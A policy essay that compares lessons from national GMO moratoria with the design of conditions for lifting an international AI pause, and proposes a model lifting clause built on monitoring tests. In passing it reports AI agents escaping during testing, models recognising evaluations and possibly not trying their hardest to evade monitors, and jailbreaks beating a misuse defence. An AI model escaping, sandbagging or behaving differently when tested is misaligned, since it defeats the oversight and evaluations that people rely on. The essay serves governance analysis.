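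NRP 59 published its results in August 2012. According to Swissinfo, the main finding was that, on present knowledge, genetically modified plants harm neither health nor the environment. Critics objected that the programme had no projects on long-term risks and relied on industry data, according to Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012). The Swiss Farmers Association made an economic argument, which safer crops would not have answered. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists* reports the association's view that the research confirmed the plants were of no use to Swiss agriculture, and that farmers would lose a competitive edge if the moratorium were lifted.

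The Swiss Parliament has extended the moratorium five times. The reasons below come from the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) and *GMO-free agriculture*, and from Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*.

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Time to develop the science |
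| 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition; GMO-free farming as a mark of quality |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 2025 | Too little data on gene-edited plants; time to consider rules for them |
| 2025 | December 2030 | Time to finish a law on those plants |

The first reason for the Swiss moratorium expired when NRP 59 reported its findings, and Parliament then relied on other reasons. From 2014 the law required the government to prepare for the moratorium's end by writing rules for growing genetically modified and ordinary crops side by side. The government proposed rules and special growing zones, but in 2017 Parliament rejected both by a clear margin and deleted the requirement.

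In 2022 the Swiss parliament gave the government until mid-2024 to draft a law on gene-edited plants. The government moved the date to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, partly to see what the European Union would do. A committee of the lower house said too little time was left to pass the law before the moratorium expired, and proposed extending the moratorium by two years (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums*, 2024). The government asked for five years, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42. The government therefore faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and the delay led to a longer moratorium.

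In the 2020–2021 consultation, 80 per cent of the 116 bodies that gave a view supported another extension, including all 25 cantons that replied. The government's expert committee on biosafety opposed it. The main research organisations took no position because, they said, the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. They were right about that, and it largely explains why NRP 59 had so little influence.

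The moratorium covers both gene editing, which raises questions that the programme did not study, and the older transgenic crops that the programme examined. Parliament could have dealt with the older crops separately. The University of St. Gallen policy brief *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues for rethinking the moratorium as evidence grows that modified plants carry no higher risk than conventional ones.

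Outside pressure on Switzerland has increased since the EU adopted its lighter rules for gene-edited plants in June 2026. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), Studer, a plant-breeding professor, warns that separate Swiss rules would make it harder to exchange plant material. Switzerland buys much of its seed from the EU and often has no test that can tell an edited variety from an ordinary one. The industry association scienceindustries considers the government's draft law too restrictive. Opponents of the technology launched a popular initiative for GMO-free food, but it failed in June 2026 with about 96,200 of the 100,000 valid signatures it needed, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*.

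### Peru and India

Peru's Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on GMOs in 2011 to protect the country's native crops, which include thousands of potato varieties. The government was supposed to use the time to survey those crops, build laboratories and train inspectors. The environment ministry did map native maize, potatoes, cotton and other plants, so Peru did more of this preparation than most countries. Congress still extended the moratorium by fourteen years in January 2021, eleven months before it was due to expire. The law had never made ending the moratorium conditional on completing the surveys. The moratorium also had support from organic exporters and well-known chefs, who use Peru's native ingredients to promote its food.

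India's regulator approved Bt brinjal in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held seven public hearings and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals. Ramesh set no end date and assigned nobody to decide whether the public was satisfied, so a single determined group of opponents could always argue that the condition was unmet. In 2020 the regulator allowed trials of two other Bt brinjal varieties if state governments agreed, but the original moratorium stayed in place. Because it has no end date, Indian politicians, unlike Swiss ones, have never had to vote on extending it.

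### Courts in Kenya and the Philippines

Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, partly because of Séralini's rat study, bypassing the country's existing biosafety law and regulator. A task force reviewed the ban, but the government did not act on its report. In October 2022, during the worst drought in forty years, a new president's cabinet lifted the ban and allowed farmers to grow genetically modified maize. A court dismissed one legal challenge to this decision in 2023, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the decision until it could rule on another, brought by a farmers' group.

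The Philippine regulator approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021 and Bt eggplant in 2022. Farmers' groups, Greenpeace and others asked the courts for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits until the developers proved the crops safe and complied with all legal requirements. The judges relied on the precautionary principle and faulted the government's arrangements for monitoring the crops. The government appealed to the Supreme Court.

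In these cases, unlike the other five, no elected body decided to continue the halt. Judges can correct a regulator that ignored the law, and the complaint about weak monitoring was fair. But an order that lasts until someone proves safety is a strong form of precaution and may never end.

### Why some halts ended and others did not

An expiry date makes politicians decide whether to extend a moratorium, but it has not forced them to end it. Four of the seven moratoria had expiry dates. New Zealand let its moratorium expire, Switzerland and Peru extended theirs, and South Australia renewed its ban three times before lifting it on the mainland five years early. Kenya's cabinet ended a ban that had no expiry date. The main advantage of an expiry date is that someone has to defend an extension in public, as Swiss governments did and Indian governments did not.

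The evidence for an independent review with a deadline is a little better, since New Zealand and South Australia both had one. It probably matters that each review addressed the reason for the halt. In South Australia, Anderson examined whether GM-free status earned farmers more money, as the law intended. In Switzerland, NRP 59 researchers mainly studied whether the plants were safe, but farmers wanted to keep GM-free status as a selling point.

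A government also chooses when to hold a review and who conducts it. In *A Review of the Independent Review*, Paull (2019) objects that Anderson, the reviewer, had argued for genetically modified crops for two decades. The South Australian Liberals may have wanted a justification for lifting the ban more than advice on whether to lift it.

Kangaroo Island provides the best evidence for the third explanation, the strength of groups that gain from a pause. The island and the mainland had the same law, expiry date and reviewer, but only island growers could point to Japanese buyers who paid extra for GM-free grain. The ban ended only on the mainland. Keeping it on the island was an easy concession, though. Anderson estimated that this would reduce the benefits of lifting the ban by less than 2 per cent.

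An explanation based on organised interests also fits Switzerland and Peru, where farmers or exporters sold their food as GMO-free. It fits much less well in Kenya, where the cabinet changed its mind because of a drought, and in the Philippines, where the plaintiffs relied more on a court than on a large group of supporters. Seven well-known cases are too few to prove any of this. Still, if some groups can show what they earn from a moratorium, a set end date or a scientific report is unlikely to end it.

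### What the South Australian moratorium cost

Of the estimates for the seven cases, Anderson's is the most transparent. It compares the profit per hectare from herbicide-tolerant modified canola with that from the most common unmodified type. In the base case, the modified crop yields 10 per cent more, sells for about 5 per cent less and earns A$38 more per hectare. With a yield advantage of 20 per cent, the gain rises to A$113 per hectare. Anderson multiplied the gain by the area that farmers would probably have switched to the modified crop, assuming that the share switched rose for five years and then levelled off.

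The estimated loss is up to A$33 million from 2004 to 2018, or A$2.2 million a year. That is about A$230 a year for each of the state's 9,400 farms. *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, a summary by the state agriculture department (PIRSA), gives the cost as approximately A$33 million, but that figure is the upper estimate.

The loss was small because modified canola was only slightly better than the alternatives. Farmers in the three Australian states that allowed it planted it on no more than about 20 per cent of their canola land. Breeders had also developed good unmodified hybrids, partly because of the Australian moratoria. The estimate leaves out some costs, such as those of a ban on carrying modified grain across the state, and the possible benefits of future crops.

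Anderson found no sign that South Australian farmers were paid more for being in a GM-free state. In Western Australia, growers earned about 6 per cent more for unmodified canola than for modified canola, even though their neighbours grew the modified kind. Prices for wheat, barley and canola were no higher in South Australia than in Victoria or Western Australia. South Australia sent 72 per cent of its canola exports to the European Union, where buyers want unmodified grain, but Western Australia and New South Wales sent almost the same share.

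This depends on keeping modified and unmodified harvests apart. Over five harvests, Western Australia's main grain handler found modified canola above the 0.9 per cent limit in only 0.04 per cent of loads. Paull points out that this limit does not help an organic farmer whose certifier tolerates none. One such farmer, Steve Marsh, lost his certification after a neighbour's modified canola blew onto his land. He sued unsuccessfully, in a case that cost about A$2 million over a loss the parties agreed was A$85,000.

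Paull also puts the price penalty for modified canola at 7.2 per cent. With Anderson's prices and yields, that penalty would reduce the base-case gain from A$38 to a little over A$20 per hectare, so the moratorium would still have cost farmers money, but less. Paull's case is stronger on public opinion. Of the 216 submissions, 78 per cent wanted to keep the ban. Anderson reported that most favoured lifting it, which is true only if 150 near-identical campaign letters are excluded.

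### Field trials and research

A research exemption did not protect research very well. In *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials with GM crops in Switzerland*, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2011) added up the costs of the NRP 59 trials of genetically modified wheat, which vandals attacked in 2008. For every euro spent on research, the organisers and the state spent another 78 cents on security against vandalism, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on official supervision.

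South Australia's moratorium left researchers with nowhere to sell their results. Anderson reports that even public funders were unwilling to pay for crops that local farmers could not plant. Bayer opened a A$14 million breeding centre in neighbouring Victoria, which had lifted its own moratorium a decade earlier, and the seed company Nuseed invested A$7 million there. Meanwhile, funding shrank for a plant genomics centre in Adelaide. These examples do not cover all research spending, and the companies may have had other reasons to choose Victoria. Still, the examples suggest that a moratorium is more likely to drive work away when a similar place next door has none.

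The Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates found no discernible economic effect from the Swiss moratorium in almost twenty years, partly because Switzerland still allows imports of approved modified food and feed. A moratorium with so little economic effect has few determined opponents, which helps to explain how it has lasted so long. Such an assessment would not, however, include losses from crops that nobody developed.

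### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

The largest claimed losses concern Golden Rice, which is engineered to provide vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin can blind or kill young children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade by not introducing the rice. They also calculated that waiting was rational only if the government believed the rice would cost at least $199 million a year. They attributed that perceived cost to the power of the rice's opponents.

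Their calculation assumes that Golden Rice was ready from the early 2000s. In *Disembedding grain* (2017), Dominic Glover and Glenn Davis Stone argue that it was not, because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues (2017) found that crossing one version into a popular Indian rice produced stunted, pale plants, because the inserted DNA disrupted a gene that controls growth. Activists did destroy a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but it was one of several.

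If opponents caused only one year of the delay, they were responsible for about 140,000 life years, a tenth of the 1.4 million lost over ten years. The annual figure is also uncertain. Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim (2006) estimated that Golden Rice could save roughly 5,500 to 40,000 lives a year in India, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used the beta-carotene.

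The Philippine ruling is a clearer case of harm from a halt, because by 2024 the regulator had approved Golden Rice and farmers had begun to harvest it. But the number of children affected is still hard to estimate. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had fallen from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, when no Golden Rice was on sale, and supplements are the most likely reason. The rice would mostly help families that supplements don't reach.

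The evidence on Bt eggplant is stronger because Bangladesh approved it in 2013, using the technology India had halted. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned about 1,200 Bangladeshi farmers to grow either the Bt variety or the same eggplant without the gene. The Bt growers harvested about 50% more and spent over a third less on pesticide. Indian farmers also spray heavily against the same pest, so the moratorium has probably cost them a good deal, although conditions in India differ.

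Estimates for Kenya are much rougher. Wesseler and colleagues (2017) calculated that adopting insect-resistant maize in 2006 could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives over a decade. The import ban began only in 2012, so it cannot account for lives lost before then.

### Zambia's refusal of maize aid

Critics of precaution most often cite Zambia's refusal of genetically modified American maize in 2002, when nearly three million Zambians needed food. Some of the maize was already in the country's warehouses, and in one area hungry villagers broke into a store and took it. Aid agencies had to find unmodified grain and move it in quickly.

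The mass starvation that many predicted did not happen. The World Food Programme brought in other grain, and the 2003 harvest was about twice the previous one. Tsioumani describes a campaign by the government and non-governmental organisations for food supplies and farming suited to Zambia's needs. The number of deaths caused by the refusal is hard to estimate because drought, poverty and AIDS were also killing people.

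That outcome does not justify the decision, because the government could not know that replacement grain would arrive in time or that the next harvest would be large. It risked many lives to avoid possible export losses and possible effects on local maize, even though milling the grain, as its neighbours asked, offered most of the same protection. A government planning a pause should therefore ask what people will use instead and whether it will reach them soon enough.

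### Did precaution prevent harm, or was there little to prevent?

Nobody has confirmed a large harm to health from eating an approved genetically modified crop, although herbicide-tolerant crops have contributed to resistant weeds and perhaps to the decline of monarch butterflies. This record could mean either that the crops were never especially dangerous, so the screening and moratoria wasted time, or that regulators and companies kept the dangerous ones off the market.

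The harm caused by approved crops does not, on its own, show whether screening works. Suppose companies develop 1,000 crops. If 1 per cent are harmful and screening catches none of them, ten harmful crops reach the market. If 10 per cent are harmful and screening catches nine in ten, it stops ninety harmful crops and ten still reach the market.

Rejected crops are the best evidence of whether screening is useful. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Julie Nordlee and colleagues (1996) tested the soybeans with blood serum from people allergic to Brazil nuts and found that the gene had transferred an allergen. Pioneer abandoned the product. This case supports screening. Australian researchers dropped a modified pea in 2005 after it caused inflammation in mice, but a later study found similar reactions to ordinary beans, which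 suggests that some rejections are false alarms.

Researchers could retest a sample of all the crops that companies or regulators abandoned on safety grounds. If many proved harmful, screening deserves much of the credit. If almost none did, the crops were probably safe anyway. But companies hold most of the records and often drop a product for commercial reasons before any safety test is complete.

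Americans ate StarLink maize that had not been approved for human consumption, and investigators confirmed no allergic reactions. This is some evidence that screening was unnecessary, but it comes from one crop over a short period. American breeders released the conventionally bred Lenape potato in the 1960s and withdrew it after finding that it contained too much of a natural toxin. If conventional breeding produces such failures about as often as genetic modification, there is little reason to screen only modified plants.

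The EU is beginning to free many gene-edited plants from most of its GMO rules, which makes a better experiment possible. Researchers could compare these plants over time with similar ones in countries that still require full assessment. They would have to decide beforehand which harms to look for, and governments would have to be able to trace what people eat, which is difficult when no test can identify an edited plant.

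Even if screening worked, that would not justify the moratoria, because the United States and Brazil screened modified crops and then grew them on a vast scale without more confirmed harm to health than Switzerland has had under its moratorium. This is a strong argument against a long halt on crops that have already passed a good assessment, but a weaker one against a short halt in a country that has no way to assess them, as was the case in Peru in 2011.

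### What carries over to AI

The GMO record suggests planning how to use a pause before it begins. New Zealand had a list of recommendations and two years to turn them into law. Switzerland paid for good research without agreeing on what its politicians would do with the results, and India required studies without organising them. AI researchers could easily repeat the Swiss experience if they spent two years learning how to detect deception in a model and then found that the pause's supporters were more worried about jobs. They could ask supporters about their concerns first, but turning the answers into conditions for lifting the pause would be harder because the supporters may not agree among themselves.

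AI work could move abroad faster than plant breeding, because a developer can rent computing power in another country while a breeder has to adapt a crop to local soil. The largest training runs are harder to move because they need huge clusters, but a small country that paused alone would probably lose its researchers, as South Australia lost some to Victoria. If the United States and China paused together, few other places could take over the work immediately.

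A halt on sales alone would also restrain AI less than it restrained crops. Korzekwa observes that limits on building nuclear power stations slowed the technology itself, because engineers learn to build stations more cheaply by building them. Restrictions on planting also slowed crop research in South Australia. Korzekwa is very unsure that limiting deployment would slow AI development in the same way, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable with little deployment.

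A temporary AI pause could become permanent if some group came to benefit from it, as Swiss farmers did from the GMO moratorium. That group would most likely be the companies with the best existing models. If a pause stopped new training but let them keep selling those models, it would protect them from new competitors, and they might argue for caution whenever it came up for renewal. Governments could weaken this incentive by taxing the extra profits or requiring the companies to license their models to others.

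The Swiss moratorium lasted partly because it cost little. An AI pause would cost developers, investors and customers far more, and they would press to end it from the start. The more immediate danger for AI is therefore that a pause collapses before anyone has used the time, especially if one country suspects another of cheating. The danger that it becomes permanent would grow later, once investors had moved their money elsewhere and the people who wanted to resume had lost influence.

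## Conditions for lifting an AI pause

A pause can collapse too early or outlast its purpose, depending largely on the terms for ending it. Drafters have given these terms little attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some weaker states stay outside the agreement. No member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a loss of reputation. The cap would rise when a condition for relaxing it was met, and raising it far enough would end the agreement.

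### Finke's criteria and recommendation

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria and ranks them, because they often conflict:

1. Accuracy: the cap rises only if the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy the condition without making AI safer.
2. Sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a legitimate way out, and so has less reason to cheat.
3. Verifiability: all the members can tell whether the condition holds.
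4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

The ranking depends on Finke's guess that the governments involved fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from AI.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the parties can end the pause only by agreeing to | Medium | Low | High | Medium (low in Finke's text) |
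| A fixed date, with a vote on extension | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

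Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, the pause would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre has taken to build so far. This would give members time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

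The two-year extension is the weak point because it would require agreement from parties that have just failed to agree on conditions. A single government that wanted to resume could end the pause by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

### Testing the ratings against the biosafety record

Finke's ratings for precedent draw on agreements about nuclear, naval and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of these includes criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its aim. Finke does not consider the Cartagena Protocol or the GMO moratoria, although several of the moratoria had a stated purpose and an end date.

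A fixed date gets a high rating for precedent, but the GMO record supports a medium rating at best. New Zealand's moratorium ended on schedule, while Switzerland and Peru renewed theirs. An AI agreement might not follow the Swiss pattern, because the Swiss parliament can extend its moratorium by a simple majority, whereas Finke's extension needs the parties' agreement. The disagreements that prolonged the Swiss moratorium could therefore end an AI pause.

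Expert consensus has no separate rating because Finke treats it as one way to measure progress in preparedness. Governments could appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approved. Finke thinks the hard part is deciding what to ask the council. If the experts estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, a government may reject their answer because it worries more about unemployment or tolerates more risk. The Swiss Parliament similarly extended its moratorium despite its researchers' findings. Verifiability depends on whether anyone has the job of declaring a consensus. It would be low under the 2010 geoengineering decision, where nobody has that job, and high with a council that votes, though governments would give up some sovereignty.

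The absence of incidents deserves a medium rating for verifiability, not the high rating Finke gives it, because importers saw no incidents for about five years while the modified rice LL601 was spreading. Finke adds that an opponent of resuming could cause an incident on purpose. AI also poses a problem that crops do not. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and training. If a pause stopped that work, the escapes would stop too, so several years without incidents would show only that the pause was working.

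The biosafety record supports a higher precedent rating for conditions based on progress in preparedness. Five governments had made labelling and tracing rules their condition for ending Europe's de facto moratorium, and approvals resumed the year after the Union adopted them. The WTO complaint added pressure, so meeting the condition doesn't fully explain the resumption. Ministers could also meet it by passing a law, whereas they cannot legislate a reliable method of aligning a model. Precedent is therefore medium for institutional preparations, such as hiring inspectors, and still low for scientific results. GMO history offers no evidence on whether an AI safety test measures the right thing, because maize, unlike some AI models, cannot detect that it is being tested.

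Governments have also left conditions to be written later. The Protocol's negotiators postponed the detailed rules on grain documents and liability, and the Parties finished both late, in 2006 and 2010. Finke relies on the example of the ozone negotiators, who needed only two years to add binding limits to their first treaty. A medium rating for precedent seems right, and five years is probably enough to write some conditions. But grain shipments continued while the biosafety Parties argued, and under Finke's default the pause would end if governments argued for long enough.

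The biosafety record adds little on the other types of condition. Nobody proposed a joint global project to develop GMOs. The Protocol lets a Party withdraw, but a Party has little reason to, since it can already approve any import it wants.

### Who decides, on what evidence and by when

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough. They leave the details of lifting open and suggest four conditions:

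- researchers in AI alignment have a years-long record of solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls limit misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus whether to lift the halt, so either government could keep it in place for the whole world. Under Finke's proposal, by contrast, one government could end it. A government that expected to lose the race after a restart would have reason to block it regardless of the evidence.

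In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary under the same title, calls these adjustable limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism would be unfair if somebody outside the companies judged the safeguards, but OpenAI has not proposed who would judge them.

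Monitoring is a sensible first condition for lifting a pause, because most other safeguards depend on someone noticing that a model is misbehaving. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. A model might therefore meet a monitorability threshold that its successor fails, so it must be possible to tighten restrictions as well as loosen them.

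| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | By when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal | Conditions still to be written | Five years, or seven with an extension | The pause ends |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Alignment record, expert consensus, misuse controls, monitored global project | No date | The pause continues |
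| OpenAI | Not stated | Proof of safeguards, starting with monitoring | No date | Not stated |

The default affects how governments behave well before the deadline. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. It would rather be first than second, but it may well prefer to wait as long as it expects its rival to wait too. If a pause lapses on a set date unless everyone renews it, every government must guess at the same time what the others will do, and a wrong guess could restart the race even though nobody wanted that. This is a good reason to keep the limits in place while the parties are still talking.

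### Could any test show that superintelligence is safe?

Some people who favour a halt would reject an end date. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the answers will come only when it is too late. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

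The case against an end date is roughly that a pause could expire before anyone had been able to measure the risk of lifting it. Researchers can only test models that exist, and a superintelligent model may differ from those in the ways that matter for safety. It could also behave well until the tests were over, and people might not survive the first failure.

Carlsmith's reply is that regulators should approve development one stage at a time, with new safety standards for each stage, rather than keep or lift a single pause. They would judge whether the next model, somewhat more capable than the last, was safe enough to build, so they would never have to certify superintelligence based on tests of today's models.

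A pause also has downsides. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith supposes a further 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A government that insisted on a formal proof of safety might keep waiting long after further delay had stopped being worthwhile. These figures are rough, and they rest on the disputable assumption that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits.

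A halt without an end date might not last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, but stopping them would be hard.

The objection holds if all limits expire on a set date, but it is much weaker if somebody must decide by that date whether to lift them, because the decision can be to keep them.

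### Vague conditions and precise ones

A vague condition can keep a temporary ban in place indefinitely because opponents can always say that nobody has met it. This has happened with India's moratorium on Bt brinjal. Requiring "strong" misuse controls and an "established consensus" on alignment could prolong an AI pause in the same way. Vagueness can also favour developers. OpenAI's loose terms allowed it to resume training within a week of announcing its September pause.

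One objection is that a precise condition can be met even when the safeguard it tests is inadequate. Finke describes a test of a defence against misuse in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model. None found a way to get them in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the original test its lifting condition, governments would have raised the cap in reliance on a defence that was about to fail.

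Drafters can specify the procedure for lifting a pause without knowing what the final evidence will look like. McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a checkable answer about who controls AI needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Only the number requires a view on the science, and the parties can revise it.

### Stockpiling for a restart

If developers know when a pause will end, they can use the time to buy chips and work out new methods, then start an enormous training run as soon as it ends. Finke cites this as a drawback of fixed end dates and adds that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. Japan prepared in a similar way under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It began designing ships of nearly twice that size while the treaty was in force, and laid down the first, the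 *Yamato*, within a year of the treaty's expiry.

The jump could be very large. If the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months throughout a five-year pause, training would become about 181 times as efficient:

2^(60/8) ≈ 181

If the stock of chips also doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. Together, the two increases would make the first training runs after the pause effectively nearly 6,000 times as powerful as the last ones before it. Both rates would probably fall during a real pause, because companies would have less reason to invest and fewer large experiments to learn from. But even a tenth of that jump would take developers far beyond any model that safety researchers had studied.

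Scher and colleagues would restrict some of the stockpiling. Their draft allows chip production to continue, but large clusters must stay in monitored facilities. Larger training runs may use only methods on an approved list, a rule that could also keep secretly developed algorithms out of use after a restart.

A better remedy is to make the end of the pause less valuable to those who have prepared for it. When New Zealand's moratorium expired in 2003, seed companies gained only the right to apply for approval case by case, and there was no rush to plant. If the cap on training runs rose in small steps, an AI developer that had stockpiled chips would have little advantage, though it could still do more runs of the permitted size than its competitors.

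### A model lifting clause

The clause below is written for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, with training capped at 10^24 operations. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. A board of nine decides on changes to the cap. The United States, China and the other parties as a group each appoint three members. Raising the cap takes six votes, including at least one from each group.
2. Before each vote, an independent panel of experts reports on models trained at the current cap. Evaluators have the models make at least 300 attempts to evade monitoring. The board may raise the cap only if the monitors caught every attempt and a separate team has repeated the result. The panel records its disagreements.
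3. The board votes within 90 days of each report and at least once a year. Members sign their votes. Those who vote against must name the evidence they are missing, and may rely only on dangers listed in the treaty.
4. If the board does not vote in time, the cap stays where it is and the decision passes to the parties' leaders, who have six months. If they do not decide either, the cap still stays, but any party may leave on four months' notice.
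5. Each approval triples the cap, at most once every six months. Developers may use only training methods on an approved list. If monitoring falls below the standard or a model escapes, the cap returns to its previous level until the board votes again.

The figure of 300 comes from the same arithmetic as seed sampling. If the monitors missed one attempt in a hundred, they would catch all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time:

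0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A perfect result is therefore good evidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred attempts of the kind the evaluators tried, but it is weaker evidence about tricks nobody thought of.

Paragraph 3 addresses the problem in Switzerland, where the reasons for the moratorium changed after the research results arrived. Governments worried about unemployment would have to list it in the treaty as a reason for the pause from the start, with its own evidence standard. The yearly vote also prevents a refusal from standing just because nobody challenges it, which can happen under Article 12 of the Protocol.

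The default in paragraph 4 combines the two proposals. As in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, deadlock never raises the cap. But if deadlock lasts long enough, any party may leave, much as Finke wants to allow in extraordinary events, so a government that blocks a decision also has something to lose.

Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would take five approvals and at least two years. After the first approval, the parties could rehearse returning to a lower cap to meet McKee's last requirement, a tested stop.

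### What happens when the experts split

Suppose a panel of twelve experts reports on 1 March 2029. The monitors caught all 300 of the model's attempts, and another team repeated the result. Seven of the experts consider this enough to lift the pause. The other five suspect that the model recognised it was being tested and did not try its hardest.

The board has until 30 May. It votes five to four in favour, one vote short, so the cap stays at 10^24. The four opponents must name the evidence they are missing. They ask for the same test to be run again while suppressing the patterns inside the model that seem to represent being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

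The panel reports again in November. If the monitors now miss 12 of the 300 attempts, the five doubters were right to be suspicious and the board may not raise the cap. If the monitors catch them all again, the opponents need to find another gap or change their votes. If two of them change their votes, the cap rises to 3 × 10^24 by seven votes to two. Some experts will still disagree, and the next round will test their doubts on more capable models.

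A split along national lines would be harder to resolve. Suppose the three members appointed by one of the great powers stay away in May and the board cannot vote. The leaders then have until 30 November. If they fail too, the earliest anyone can leave is 30 March 2030, so a boycott alone could hold the others to the cap for ten months at most. The clause is meant to bring the absent members back by making them fear a collapse, but this might not work, and a government that wanted the pause to fail could boycott the board for that purpose. A bloc could also attend every year and vote no, citing a new gap each time. The parties could reduce that risk by also allowing withdrawal after three refusals in a row.

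Sharing the evidence needed to lift a pause may be the greatest obstacle. Carlsmith points out that a domestic regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but that no such neutral body exists between rival powers. If Chinese experts helped to evaluate an American model, the US government would assume that China had obtained the model's algorithms. The monitoring test requires disclosing fewer secrets than a full safety case, since foreign observers mainly have to see which attempts the monitors caught. They would still have to trust that the model they were shown was the real one, and that its developers had not trained it to fail at evading the monitors.
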